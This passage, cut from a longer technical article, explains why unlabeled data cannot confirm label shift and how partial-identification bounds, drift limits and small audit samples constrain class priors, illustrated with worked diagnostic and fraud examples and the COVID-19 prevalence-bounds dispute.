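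Infinitely many other explanations fit batch A. For any three probabilities of disease, one at each score level, some prior and class-conditional distributions produce both those probabilities and batch A. A monitor who can limit how much the class-conditional distributions have changed can rule out many of these explanations, but that limit has to come from outside the unlabeled data.

The accuracy column illustrates a general result from *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022). The paper proves that even a monitor with perfect knowledge of the source distribution and the target input distribution can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if some assumption about the shift singles out one value of q(y | x) for each input. No method of estimating accuracy therefore works for every kind of shift. In the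 paper's example, two overlapping bell curves change their proportions, and the same target inputs fit both label shift and covariate shift. The two assumptions imply different error rates for every classifier, so no method can be right under both. For batch A, the corresponding accuracies are 84% and 81%.

A guarantee that has to hold under every reading can require flagging many more patients than label shift alone would. Suppose a clinic wants to flag at least 90% of sick patients in batch A. Under label shift, it can do this by flagging everyone with a medium or high score, which is 48% of the batch. In the second row of the table, the same rule finds only 330 of 500 sick patients. To reach 450, the clinic would also have to flag about 70% of the patients with low scores, bringing the total to about 85% of the batch. Without labels, the clinic can't know whether the extra flags are necessary.

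*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result for prediction sets, which list the possible classes of a case. The proof uses two target distributions with identical inputs. Both contain the same cases of some class in one region of the input space, but only the second also contains that class in another region, where the classifier gives it a poor score. A rule that sees no target labels produces the same lists for both distributions. If those lists include the class for enough of its cases under the second distribution, they are longer than necessary under the first. In a simulation of this construction, all 180 pairs of outputs from label-free rules were identical, as the proof requires. The result places no restriction on how the relationship between inputs and labels can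 change. Han and colleagues note that it does not rule out guarantees under label shift, covariate shift or another assumption that links source and target.

### Covariate shift cannot fail the test

The calculation behind the last row of the table works for any batch whose inputs lie within the source's *support*, meaning that they could also have occurred in the source data. For such a batch, q(x) p(y | x) is a valid joint distribution that matches the observed inputs. The source data do not supply p(y | x) for inputs outside the support.

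Unlabeled data can rule out label shift, but they can never rule out covariate shift within the source's support. Batches B and C both violate label shift but fit covariate shift perfectly, with prevalences of about 15% and 5%.

Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, states that data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift under this support condition. That is true of batch A and every other batch that meets the mixture condition. For batch B, the unlabeled scores do rule out label shift, but no batch could rule out covariate shift. A monitor who rejects label shift and assumes covariate shift instead has therefore gained no evidence for the new assumption.

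A weaker assumption that allows both covariate shift and label shift does not determine the prevalence. Tasche examines one called *factorizable joint shift*, under which the importance weight of a case is a factor for its input multiplied by a factor for its class. With two classes, this means that the odds of disease (the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease) change by the same factor at every score level. In batch A, a factor of 1 gives covariate shift and a prevalence of 15%, a factor of 3.9 gives label shift and a prevalence of 30%, and a factor of 17 gives a prevalence of 50%. All three fit the scores equally well.

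### A class that comes to resemble another

In the second reading of batch A, 60% of the positives score like source positives and 40% score like source negatives. An estimator that assumes label shift counts only the first group as positive, so it returns 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30. In general, its estimate is the true prior multiplied by the share of positives that still score like source positives.

Fraud is the clearest deployment example, because fraudsters have a reason to make their transactions look legitimate. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) describes attackers who adapt their methods while keeping the statistical profile of legitimate transactions. If fraud doubles from 2% to 4% of transactions while half the fraudsters learn to pass for ordinary customers, the estimated fraud rate stays at 2%. If half learn to do this while the true rate stays at 2%,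 the estimate falls to 1%, which looks like an improvement on the monitor.

A similar shift can occur in medicine when a hospital begins testing people with milder symptoms. The classifier may score the new positives as healthy. This shift is undetectable only if the new positives' scores are distributed like some mixture of the old classes' scores. If the new positives mostly receive medium scores, the batch will have too many medium scores, as batch B does.

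### Drifts that cancel

In the third reading of batch A, the positives look less sick than before and the negatives look less healthy. This might happen if a change in image processing blurred small lesions and added spots to healthy tissue. Of the 300 positives, 30 have moved from a high score to a low one, and 30 of the 700 negatives have moved from low to high. The estimated prior of 0.30 is still correct, but the classifier's sensitivity has fallen from 0.70 to 0.60 and its specificity from 0.90 to 0.86.

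This cancellation depends on the sizes of the classes, so the estimate goes wrong when the prevalence changes. With the same drifted classes and a true prior of 0.10, high scores would make up about 19% of the batch, and the estimate would be 0.15. The test would still not detect the drift, because both drifted classes keep a medium share of 0.20.

Other cancelling drifts are easier to detect. Suppose the share of medium scores rose to 0.34 among positives and fell to 0.14 among negatives. With a prior of 0.30, the batch's medium share would still be 0.20. With a prior of 0.10, it would be 0.16, which no mixture of the source classes can produce. Testing several batches with different prevalences can reveal such drift, provided the class-conditional distributions do not change again between batches.

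Two equally common classes can exchange their score distributions completely without changing the mixture, and when there are many classes, many pairs can do this at once. Han and colleagues use such pairs in one of their proofs.

### A changed labeling rule

The meaning of a class can also change while the inputs stay the same. If a medical committee lowers the blood-sugar threshold for diabetes, some patients move from the negative class to the positive class without any change in their bodies. Suppose label shift holds in batch A, with 300 positives and 700 negatives, and a new definition then makes 200 of the negatives positive: 140 with low scores, 40 with medium scores and 20 with high scores. The counts are now identical to those in the second reading. Labels for the target cases would show that the positives had changed, but not whether the cause was a new definition or sick patients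 who looked healthier.

Several experiments simulate this kind of shift by relabeling cases without changing their inputs. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) studied tabular foundation models, networks that read a set of labeled examples and then classify the rows of a table without further training. Their detector briefly retrains the last part of the network to contradict its own predictions on the new batch while staying correct on labeled source cases. If the network can easily do both, the batch probably differs from the source data.

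Nguyen and colleagues changed the labeling rule by permuting the class names in the target data. With two classes this swaps the labels, so an accuracy of 99% becomes 1%. Across the ten datasets, accuracy fell by between 52 and 98 percentage points. They measured detection by the probability that a detector rates a shifted batch as more suspicious than an unshifted one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. On nine of the ten datasets, this probability stayed within 0.03 of its value without any shift. On the tenth, a dataset of forest types, it rose from 0.57 to 0.79. They attribute the rise to their sampling procedure, which had slightly altered the inputs.

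When only the class frequencies changed, so that label shift held, the detector instead scored 0.92 or more on seven of the ten datasets, although accuracy barely changed. It therefore usually raised an alarm when the label-shift assumption was true and raised none when it was badly wrong, which is the opposite of what someone testing that assumption needs. The experiment used only two random seeds, but the lack of alarms under relabeling isn't due to chance, because the detector doesn't use target labels.

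The fraud test in Solozobov's paper used 590,540 online transactions over 182 days. A simple classifier trained on the first 30 days supplied the reference, and three monitors tracked its scores, its uncertainty and 52 input features across five later windows.

| Simulated change | Windows in which the monitors detected it |
|---|---|
| Noise added to three features | 5 of 5 |
| Noise added and some labels flipped | 5 of 5 |
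| Fraud relabeled as legitimate, features untouched | 0 of 5 |

In the relabeling scenario, the recorded fraud rate fell to 0.2% in the last of the five windows, compared with 3.4% in the original data. The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of frauds it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, fell from 0.16 in the first window to 0.01 in the last. The monitors' readings were identical to those for the unaltered data. The paper presents this scenario as evasion by fraudsters, but real evasion would change the features of the fraudulent transactions. Relabeling is more like changing the definition of fraud, or having investigators stop confirming cases.

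The lack of an alarm was expected in both experiments, because a monitor that reads only inputs must give the same output for the same inputs. It serves as a check that no labels leaked into the program. The falls in accuracy and F1 are more informative, because they show how far performance can drop while the monitor's output stays the same. They do not show how often such shifts happen, since the researchers injected them.

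### Changes that the summary discards

Even comparing the complete input distributions cannot reveal the shifts described so far. A fourth kind is hidden only because the monitor uses a summary of the inputs that leaves out the relevant information, so a better summary can reveal it.

*Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) gives an extreme example. A sequential test monitored the distribution of a summary, the confidence of a classifier trained on handwritten digits. When ordinary handwritten letters replaced the digits, the test detected the change quickly. The experiment then replaced each digit with a letter that had received nearly the same confidence. The test did not detect this change, although the stream no longer contained any digits and anyone looking at the images would have seen the difference.

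The paper divides the difference between two distributions into a part that the chosen score can detect and a part that it cannot. The undetectable part disappears if the score is the ratio of each input's target probability to its source probability. This ratio isn't known in advance, but a classifier trained to distinguish reweighted source cases from target cases approximates it. Hallberg Szabadváry warns that a score designed for one target distribution can fail to detect a shift to another, and suggests combining several scores.

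A monitor usually can't tell from the scores alone whether a better summary of the data would reveal the shift. Fraudulent transactions that score like legitimate ones may still come from unusual devices or at unusual hours, and a test that includes those features could expose them. If they match legitimate transactions on every recorded feature, no summary of those features will expose them. Detecting the shift then requires labels or a new measurement, such as a laboratory result that the classifier does not use.

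A test can miss a change because it summarizes the data poorly, and this is easily mistaken for a limit on what unlabeled data can reveal. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, cites *Conformal Blindness* (2026) for the claim that a change can preserve the input distribution and escape detection. In the example that *Conformal Blindness* constructs, however, the average input and average outcome both move, in a fixed proportion that leaves the chosen score's distribution unchanged. Comparing the average input before and after the change would detect it.

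### How often real drift stays hidden

The proof shows that invisible shifts exist, but not how common they are. One could reply that its constructions are worst cases, and that a real change in the classes usually alters the inputs too. *Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) starts from a similar observation, that many models work well on data quite unlike their source data, although worst-case theory rarely guarantees it.

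The geometry of the mixture condition supports the reply. With two classes and a summary of 20 levels, label shift imposes 18 equalities, and a drift in a random direction would almost never satisfy them all. But the shifts described above do not have random directions. Imitation moves one class straight toward the other, which is the same direction in which a change in prevalence moves the batch. A new definition of a disease does not change the input distribution.

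A test with a realistic sample size can also miss a drift that is detectable in principle. If the drifted positives in the second reading had a medium share of 0.24 instead of 0.20, the batch's medium share would be 0.22. With 1,000 target cases and 500 source cases per class, the chi-square test detects an excess of that size only about 19% of the time. The true prevalence would still be 0.50, but the estimate would be close to 0.30.

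Some evidence suggests that natural shifts are detectable in unlabeled data. Besides their relabeling experiment, Nguyen and colleagues tested their detector on 14 datasets with existing shifts, seven of which lowered the model's accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the better of two versions detected at least 99% of the shifted batches on six of those seven datasets and 71% on the other. These figures are probably optimistic, because the team chose a training setting for each dataset using data already known to be shifted. The datasets also all had known changes in their inputs, so they provide little evidence of how often the classes change when the inputs do not. And the detector is designed to flag any harmful change, including some that label shift would permit.

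Methods that estimate accuracy from unlabeled data have a similar limit. Garg and colleagues propose a method that sets a confidence threshold on source data and predicts that target accuracy will equal the share of target cases above it. On a range of image and text datasets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. They nevertheless conclude from their theorem that the method must fail on some shifts.

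Solozobov calls drift in both the features and the labels the most realistic scenario for fraud, and the monitors detected it in every window. But the second study, on credit, shows that the alarm carried no information about the labels. It covered 1.37 million loans from 2008 to 2018 and added identical noise to the inputs in two scenarios, one of which also flipped up to 20% of the labels. Every monitor gave exactly the same reading in both, so the alarm came from the noise. The unaltered data also drifted so much that the feature monitor was above its threshold in every year after the first, so an alarm alone could not identify the years in which the labels had changed.

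The fact that real drift moves the inputs is therefore not enough for a test of label shift. The scores in batch A have moved far from the source data, and label shift accounts for all of the movement. The reply holds only if harmful changes move the inputs in a direction that no change in the priors can reproduce, by an amount large enough to detect with the available sample, and in features that the summary retains.

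Bhattacharjee and colleagues give one set of conditions under which unlabeled target data are enough to build an accurate classifier. They assume that some representation of the inputs keeps everything needed to classify the source data, places target cases near source cases, and gives neighboring cases the same best label. Several candidate representations may appear to do this, and unlabeled target data can rule out those that place target cases far from all source cases. The unlabeled data are sufficient if every remaining candidate also assigns the right labels in the target data, which is itself a claim about target labels. In one of their examples, two remaining candidates disagree about the labels, and choosing between them requires labeled target cases.

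Knowledge of the deployment can sometimes support such a claim. A hospital may know that the definition of the disease, the scanners and the referral rules have not changed. It may also have records of earlier shifts for which the labels eventually arrived. If every past change in the class-conditional distributions also violated the mixture condition, passing the test is stronger evidence than it would be without those records. Such records are less useful in fraud detection, where the people being monitored can learn which changes set off an alarm and avoid them.

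## Bounding the class priors when the class-conditionals may have drifted

Batch A fits a prior of 0.30 under label shift, 0.15 under covariate shift, and 0.50 if two fifths of the positives now score like healthy patients. A monitor who does not know which of these is true can still rule out some priors by setting a limit on how far the class-conditional distributions may have moved and reporting every prior that fits the batch within that limit. Economists call this *partial identification*. The *identified set* contains all values of a quantity that fit the observed distributions and the stated assumptions.

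With no limit on the drift, the set contains every prior from 0 to 1. If positives and negatives in the target both have the score distribution of batch A (52% low, 20% medium and 28% high), any proportion of positives would produce that batch.

Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, faced a similar problem. By 6 April 2020, Illinois had tested about 0.5% of its population. Without any assumption about infections among untested people, the interval for the share of the population infected was more than 0.99 wide. Every narrower interval required an assumption. Assumptions are therefore worth adding one at a time, so that a reader can see how much each one narrows the interval.

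### Only one class may drift

Suppose the negatives have kept their score distribution, but the positives may have changed in any way, perhaps because a new variant of the disease looks different on a scan. If r₊ is the new distribution of the positives, then

q(s) = π r₊(s) + (1 − π) p₋(s).

The monitor does not know r₊, but none of its shares can be negative. The negatives' contribution, (1 − π) p₋(s), therefore cannot exceed the observed share at any score level, so

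1 − π ≤ the smallest value of q(s)/p₋(s).

In batch A this ratio is 0.52/0.70 = 0.743 for low scores, 1 for medium scores and 2.8 for high scores. Negatives make up at most 74.3% of the batch, so the prior is at least 0.257. The prior could be as high as 1, because all the cases could be positives with a new score distribution.

If the positives are stable and the negatives may have drifted, the same argument gives an upper bound on the positive prior. The smallest value of q(s)/p₊(s) is 0.28/0.70 = 0.40, so the positive prior is between 0 and 0.40.

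| Assumption | Batch A | Batch B | Batch C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only positives may drift | 0.257 to 1 | 0.357 to 1 | 0.50 to 1 |
| Only negatives may drift | 0 to 0.40 | 0 to 0.357 | 0 to 0.071 |
| Neither class drifts | 0.30 | no prior fits | no prior fits |

For batch C, the bound on the share of sick patients depends on which class is stable. In one case at least half of the patients are sick, and in the other at most 7% are. Choosing between the two requires outside knowledge.

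In batch B, the two intervals meet at 0.357, but label shift does not hold at that prior. If the prior is 0.357 and the negatives are stable, then none of the positives have a low score and 48% have a medium score, so the positives must have drifted. A prior can therefore lie in both intervals even if no prior is compatible with both classes being stable.

Merging score levels can only widen these intervals. If the monitor kept only yes-or-no predictions and counted high scores as positive, the smallest ratio for stable negatives in batch A would be 0.72/0.90 = 0.80, and the lower bound on the prior would fall from 0.257 to 0.20.

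### Mixture proportion estimation

Estimating how much of a known distribution is present in a mixture is called *mixture proportion estimation*. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2016), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, prove the result used above, that the largest possible share is the smallest value of the mixture's density divided by the known distribution's density. The true share may be smaller, because some of the cases attributed to the known distribution can always be reassigned to the unknown one without changing the mixture. The unknown distribution then looks a little more like the known one.

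The two shares are equal if the unknown distribution is *irreducible* with respect to the known one, meaning that the unknown distribution contains no portion of the known one. In the small example, this requires at least one score level that some negatives receive but no drifted positives do. The prior for batch A would then be exactly 0.257, but irreducibility is doubtful because 10% of the source positives already had low scores.

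Most software for mixture proportion estimation assumes irreducibility and reports the largest share as its estimate. Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, derive the resulting error:

largest share = true share + (1 − true share) × (largest share of the known distribution inside the unknown one).

Suppose label shift holds in batch A, so that the true share of negatives is 0.70. The negatives' distribution can make up as much as 0.10/0.70 = 1/7 of the source positives' distribution, so it can account for at most 0.70 + 0.30 × 1/7 = 0.743 of the batch. The software's answer is therefore a valid upper bound on the share of negatives, but too high as an estimate of it. Zhu and colleagues give the practical example of underreported health conditions. Some people who do not report a condition have it and resemble those who do report it,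 so the standard estimate of the reporting share is too high.

They also show that irreducibility is unnecessary if the monitor knows the class probabilities in one part of the input space. If 94% of the low-scoring cases in batch A are healthy, healthy cases make up 0.94 × 0.743 = 0.70 of the batch. If the monitor knows only that at most 97% of the low-scoring cases are healthy, the lower bound on the positive prior still rises from 0.257 to 0.28.

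### Ranges for sensitivity and specificity

In most deployments both classes may have drifted, but neither is likely to have changed beyond recognition. For a yes-or-no classifier, the monitor can express this as a range for the sensitivity and a range for the specificity in the target data. The adjusted count, rewritten in terms of specificity, then gives a prior for each pair of values:

prior = (positive rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

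With high scores counted as positive, batch A has a positive rate of 0.28. Suppose that the sensitivity, 0.70 in the source data, is between 0.60 and 0.80 in the target data, and that the specificity, 0.90 in the source data, is between 0.85 and 0.95. The prior falls as sensitivity rises, and rises with specificity, so its extremes are

(0.28 + 0.85 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.13/0.65 = 0.20 and

(0.28 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.23/0.55 = 0.42.

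A weak classifier gives a wider interval for the same amount of drift. For small drifts, the formula implies

change in prior ≈ [(1 − π) × change in specificity − π × change in sensitivity] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The denominator is 0.60 for the example classifier. It is 0.30 for a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.70, so the same error has twice the effect. At a prior of 0.30, this weaker classifier would have a positive rate of 0.39, and the same margins of 0.10 and 0.05 would give an interval from 0.11 to 0.56.

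The approximation also shows that, for a rare disease, nearly all of the uncertainty in the estimated prevalence comes from false positives. If the disease affects 1% of patients, a one-percentage-point drop in the example classifier's specificity changes the estimate by about 1.7 points, which is more than the true prevalence. A ten-point drop in its sensitivity changes the estimate by less than 0.2 points.

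### The dispute over COVID-19 prevalence

A monitor could bound the probability that a prediction is right instead of bounding sensitivity. Economists disagreed about this choice early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when few people had been tested and nobody knew how many infections the tests missed.

Manski and Molinari assumed that the tests gave no false positives and that infection was at least as common among tested people as among untested people. To account for missed infections, they assumed that the *negative predictive value*, the probability that someone who tests negative is uninfected, was between 0.6 and 0.9. The resulting intervals for the infected share of the population as of 6 April 2020 were 0.1% to 51.7% in Illinois, 0.8% to 64.5% in New York and 0.3% to 51.0% in Italy. Although wide, the intervals still implied that at most 8.6% of everyone infected in Italy had died, compared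 with 12.5% of people with confirmed infections.

Stoye (2021), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, agrees with the general approach but objects to assuming limits on predictive values. A predictive value depends on the prevalence, so limiting it already assumes something about the prevalence. If up to 40% of people with negative results may be infected, the upper bound on prevalence cannot fall below 40%, even if every test comes back negative.

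Stoye works through a case in which 10% of tests are positive. Manski and Molinari's limits then imply that between 19% and 46% of the tested people are infected and that the test detects only 22% to 53% of infections, which Stoye considers far too low. Stoye instead uses medical studies to limit sensitivity to between 0.70 and 0.95, which implies that between 10.5% and 14.3% of the tested people are infected. On the first day of the Illinois data, this lowers the upper bound for the whole state from 0.455 to 0.131. The upper bounds for 6 April differ as follows.

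| | Limits on negative predictive value | Limits on sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 0.517 | 0.279 |
| New York | 0.645 | 0.583 |
| Italy | 0.510 | 0.263 |

Manski and Molinari based their limits on predictive value on experts quoted as saying that at least 30% of negative findings were false. They found it unclear whether this figure referred to predictive value or sensitivity, and noted that a researcher could limit sensitivity instead. Stoye replies that the study behind the figure plainly estimates one minus the sensitivity. Stoye also points out that Manski and Molinari's limits have a strong implication, which they did not intend. Under those limits, the sensitivity of New York's tests must have risen between mid-March and early April, because the implied ranges (0.28 to 0.61 and 0.63 to 0.87) do not overlap.

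A monitor must likewise choose whether to set ranges for sensitivity and specificity or for the predictive values. The first option relaxes label shift, which keeps sensitivity and specificity fixed, and the second relaxes covariate shift, which keeps the predictive values fixed. In the source data, 44% of cases with high scores and 3.6% of all other cases are positive. Letting these figures vary between 35% and 50% and between 2% and 5%, respectively, puts the prior for batch A between 0.11 and 0.18. This interval does not overlap the one from 0.20 to 0.42, which comes from ranges for sensitivity and specificity. Both intervals allow for some drift, but they differ because they start from different assumptions about what stays the same.

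Stoye's argument is convincing when the disease causes the score and the prevalence has probably changed. It is weaker when the inputs cause the label, because the predictive values may then be more stable than sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity isn't constant either. Stoye mentions that tests may detect fewer infections among people without symptoms, but a range for sensitivity can allow for this because it only has to contain the true value.

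### Error rates that move together

The interval from 0.20 to 0.42 assumes that every combination of sensitivity and specificity in the two ranges is possible. Knowing how the two rates move together can narrow the interval a great deal. Suppose a change in image quality makes the classifier better or worse on both classes at once, so that (sensitivity, specificity) lies on the line between (0.60, 0.85) and (0.80, 0.95). The prior then ranges only from 0.13/0.45 = 0.289 to 0.23/0.75 = 0.307, because the extra missed cases and the extra false positives nearly cancel.

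A change that raises all scores instead increases sensitivity and reduces specificity, as lowering the threshold would. The pair can then lie anywhere between (0.60, 0.95) and (0.80, 0.85). These two combinations produced the ends of the original interval, so the interval does not narrow.

Obradović (2023), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, found a similar link in studies of test accuracy. These studies compare a new test with an imperfect reference test, so they cannot determine the new test's sensitivity and specificity exactly. But the number of positive results on the new test is known. If more of them are true positives, fewer can be false positives, so a higher sensitivity goes with a higher specificity. If the accuracy of the reference test is known, the possible pairs of sensitivity and specificity form a line segment.

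In one of Obradović's examples, the possible pairs of sensitivity and specificity lie on the segment from (0.80, 0.80) to (1, 1). If 28% of a new population tests positive, the prevalence is between 0.13 and 0.28. Allowing every combination of the two values, instead of only the pairs on the segment, would widen that range to 0.10 to 0.35. If half the population tests positive, every pair on the segment gives a prevalence of exactly 0.50, although the sensitivity and specificity remain unknown.

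The same paper shows that source error rates can be wrong before any drift occurs. In the final study its manufacturer submitted for approval, a widely used COVID-19 antigen test appeared to miss 15.4% of infections. But the study identified infections with a laboratory test that makes errors too. Obradović estimates that the antigen test actually misses between 20% and 23.9% of infections, assuming that the laboratory test detects 90% of infections, never gives a false positive, and tends to miss the same infections as the antigen test. A monitor whose source labels come from an imperfect test should allow for label errors as well as drift.

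### Several classes and score levels

In 1995, Horowitz and Manski derived bounds for *contaminated data*, in which an unknown part of the sample, up to a stated share, comes from an arbitrary distribution. Manski and Molinari obtained the same bounds in *Skip Sequencing* (2008) for wrong answers to a yes-or-no survey question. If at most a share λ of all answers are wrong, the true share of positives differs from the reported one by at most λ. So if the classifier is wrong about at most 20% of the patients in batch A, the prior is between 0.08 and 0.48. This excludes the reading in which half the patients are sick, because the classifier would then be wrong about 32% of all patients.

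A limit on the error rate within each class can be much more informative than a limit on the overall error rate. In their example, 7.3% of older men reported needing help with bathing. If up to 25% of all answers might be wrong, the true share could be as high as 32.3%, since every wrong answer might conceal a need for help. If at least 75% of the men who needed help and at least 75% of those who didn't answered correctly, the true share could be no higher than 9.7%.

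*Partial identification of probability distributions with misclassified data* (Molinari, 2008) covers variables with more than two values. The researcher writes what is known about the errors as restrictions on a matrix of misclassification probabilities, the counterpart of the confusion matrix. Molinari applied the method to survey data on types of pension plan. Nicoletti, Peracchi and Foliano (2011) combined this approach with bounds for missing incomes to study poverty rates.

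For a classifier with many classes or score levels, a monitor can compute the bounds with a *linear program*, which finds the smallest or largest value of a sum under linear restrictions. The priors and the drifted distributions are both unknown, and their products are not linear. The solution is to work with u(y, s), the share of the batch that belongs to class y and has score level s. The prior of class y is then π(y) = Σ u(y, s), summed over the score levels. For each class k, the program minimizes and then maximizes π(k) under these restrictions:

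- Σ u(y, s) = q(s) for every score level, summed over the classes
- L(s | y) π(y) ≤ u(y, s) ≤ U(s | y) π(y) for every class and level
- u(y, s) ≥ 0

L and U are the lowest and highest shares that the monitor allows for each score level within each class. With ten classes and 20 levels, there are only 200 unknowns, and standard software solves the 20 programs almost instantly. The region of Li and colleagues, described earlier, has a similar form, but its intervals allow only for sampling error, not drift.

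The table below gives the results for the small example if each share in the confusion matrix may have moved by up to a given amount.

| Largest drift in any share | Batch A | Batch B | Batch C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | none | none |
| 0.05 | 0.22 to 0.38 | none | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.25 to 0.42 | 0 to 0.08 |
| 0.20 | 0 to 0.56 | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0 to 0.10 |

The monitor can calculate how much drift would overturn a conclusion instead of choosing one row. Batch A suggests that the disease has become more common than in the source data, where the prior was 0.10. This conclusion holds as long as no share has moved by more than about 0.12. For batch C, even a drift of 0.20 cannot raise the prior above 0.10.

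Some monitoring tasks only require checking whether a class's share exceeds a limit. In *Learning to Test*, Zheng, Deng and colleagues (2026) developed a test for systems such as power grids that uses only operating conditions to check whether the share of unstable outcomes has become too high. The test assumes that the distribution of a summary of these conditions stays the same within the stable and unstable classes. When they deliberately violated this assumption, the test's decisions stayed correct as long as the violation was smaller than the safety margin.

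### Empty sets and misleadingly narrow ones

If the identified set is empty, no combination of prior and permitted drift can reproduce the batch. Sampling error aside, at least one assumption must then be false. In batch B, 30% of cases have a medium score, but a drift limit of 0.05 allows at most 25% in either class, so that limit cannot be right. A test of label shift checks the special case in which the limit is zero. Obradović notes that, for yes-or-no predictions, the stated limits are also wrong if no permitted pair of error rates can produce the observed positive rate.

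When the set is empty, the monitor can raise the limit until some prior fits. The true drift must be at least as large as the smallest limit that works, which is 0.10 for batch B and 0.05 for batch C. For batch A, the smallest limit is zero, although the hidden drifts described earlier also fit.

Raising the limit just far enough to fit the batch produces a set that looks more precise than it is. With a limit of 0.10, the interval for batch B is half as wide as the one for batch A, even though batch A fits label shift perfectly and batch B does not. Fitting batch B uses up the whole allowance for medium scores, which leaves the classes little room to drift in other ways. For batch C, a limit of 0.05 shrinks the interval to a single value, zero. If the true drift is larger than the limit, even a very narrow set can exclude the true prior. The monitor should therefore choose the limit before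 seeing the batch and report both the interval and the smallest limit that fits.

### Adding sampling error

The calculations so far treat the observed shares as exact. With 1,000 cases, batch A's positive rate of 0.28 has a standard error of 0.014. Dividing this by the denominators used earlier, 0.65 and 0.55, gives standard errors of 0.022 for the lower end of the interval and 0.026 for the upper end. A 95% confidence interval then runs from about 0.16 to 0.46, compared with 0.20 to 0.42 without sampling error. With 100,000 cases it would be almost exactly 0.20 to 0.42, and a larger sample could not make it narrower than that.

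This interval extends each end by 1.645 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96, because the true prior can't be near both ends of a wide interval and so, in practice, can be missed on only one side. Imbens and Manski's general method also covers intervals so narrow that the true value can be near both ends. *Bridge-Anchored Partial Identification of a Target Mean under Outcome-Model Drift* (Lee, Jeon and Yang, 2026) uses their method for a related problem.

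If the monitor states the drift relative to the *measured* source rates, errors in those rates also widen the interval. With 500 source cases per class, the sensitivity is uncertain by about 0.04 and the specificity by about 0.03. Widening both ranges by these amounts extends the interval from 0.20–0.42 to 0.15–0.48, before allowing for sampling error in the batch. If the monitor instead states absolute ranges for the target rates, based on other evidence, the interval doesn't need this extra widening.

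The one-class bounds need more care because they depend on the smallest of several estimated ratios. With 100 score levels and about ten target cases in each, some estimated ratio will be far too small by chance. This makes the estimated share of stable negatives too low and the interval for the prior too narrow. It is safer to compute a Bonferroni-corrected upper confidence limit for each ratio and use the smallest limit.

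Obradović warns that simpler intervals have a similar problem. They can be valid for any fixed distribution as the sample grows, yet at every sample size there may be some distribution for which they usually miss the true value. Obradović therefore checks each candidate pair of error rates against a set of inequalities on averages, using a bootstrap that accounts for which inequalities are close to binding. Stoye points out that sampling error mattered little in the COVID-19 dispute because the samples were large and the intervals were wide. For a monitor with a thousand cases, sampling error can be similar in size to the width of the bounds.

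### Where drift limits come from

The best evidence of how far error rates may have drifted is usually how much they have varied at other sites or in earlier audits. If a classifier has run at nine hospitals, the monitor can use the range of sensitivities measured there. If a tenth hospital is comparable and the ten come in no particular order, its sensitivity has a 2 in 10 chance of falling outside that range, because each hospital is equally likely to have the highest or the lowest. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 39 earlier hospitals, and using a range for specificity adds a similar risk. With only a few sites, the range should be wider than the one observed.

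Evidence about error rates from other studies may not carry over. For the survey question about bathing, one study of elderly patients implied that up to 36% of answers might be wrong, while a study that interviewed people twice suggested at most 17%. Manski and Molinari call these figures only suggestive because the surveys and populations differed from theirs. They recommend running a small validation study if the literature offers no credible limit. Obradović mentions that clinical experience, including autopsies, biopsies and patients' responses to treatment, can also help show a test's errors without a perfect reference test.

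Sometimes a recorded variable explains part of the drift, so the limit on drift only has to cover the rest. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) assumes that the other inputs keep their distribution among cases with the same class and the same value of some observed variable, such as age. Suppose older patients with the disease tend to score lower, and the disease has spread mainly among the old. The distribution of scores among all positives has then changed, even though it is the same as before among positives of any given age. A monitor who knows the patients' ages can estimate the prevalence in each age group and take the average.

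A related measurement can also reveal some of the drift. Lee and colleagues wanted to estimate kindergarten mathematics scores for children who had none recorded, using an earlier group of children as the source. Both groups had taken tests at the end of preschool. Changes in the preschool results show how part of the relationship has drifted, and the reader sets a limit on any further drift in the mathematics scores. Agreement among several preschool tests shows that they drifted together, but not that the mathematics scores drifted with them. The width of the interval depends on the chosen limit and on how much of the variation in mathematics scores the preschool tests leave unexplained.

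A point estimate from the adjusted count assumes that the drift is exactly zero. That assumption is a guess, just as drift limits are, so the objection that an interval built on guesses only looks rigorous applies to the point estimate too. Obradović answers the objection in a similar way, pointing out that researchers who find it implausible to know a reference test's approximate accuracy routinely assume that the test is perfect.

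This reply shows that an interval requires no more faith than a point estimate. It does not show that any particular limit is correct, and the COVID-19 dispute shows that careful researchers can disagree about which limits are credible. Manski and Molinari criticize the common practice of trying several strong assumptions, because all of them may be unrealistic. A table of drift limits avoids this problem because each row allows everything the row above it allows. Readers who distrust the monitor's limit can look up their own, and labels for a few target cases can show whether the monitor's limit was too small.

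## Using a small audit sample to check label shift

Batch A contains 520 patients with a low score. If label shift holds, 30 of them are sick. If two fifths of sick patients now score like healthy ones, 170 of them are sick. We cannot tell from the scores alone which is true, but labeling a dozen of the 520, chosen at random, is usually enough to tell.

An *audit sample* is a small set of target cases whose true labels the monitor obtains on purpose. The unlabeled data already supply the distribution of the inputs, q(x), but leave open how the classes fall within it, q(y | x). Each label is one observation of that missing part. The four readings of batch A described earlier agree on every score but predict different shares of positives:

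| Reading | All cases | Low scores | Medium scores | High scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 30% | 5.8% | 30% | 75% |
| Positives drifted | 50% | 33% | 50% | 82% |
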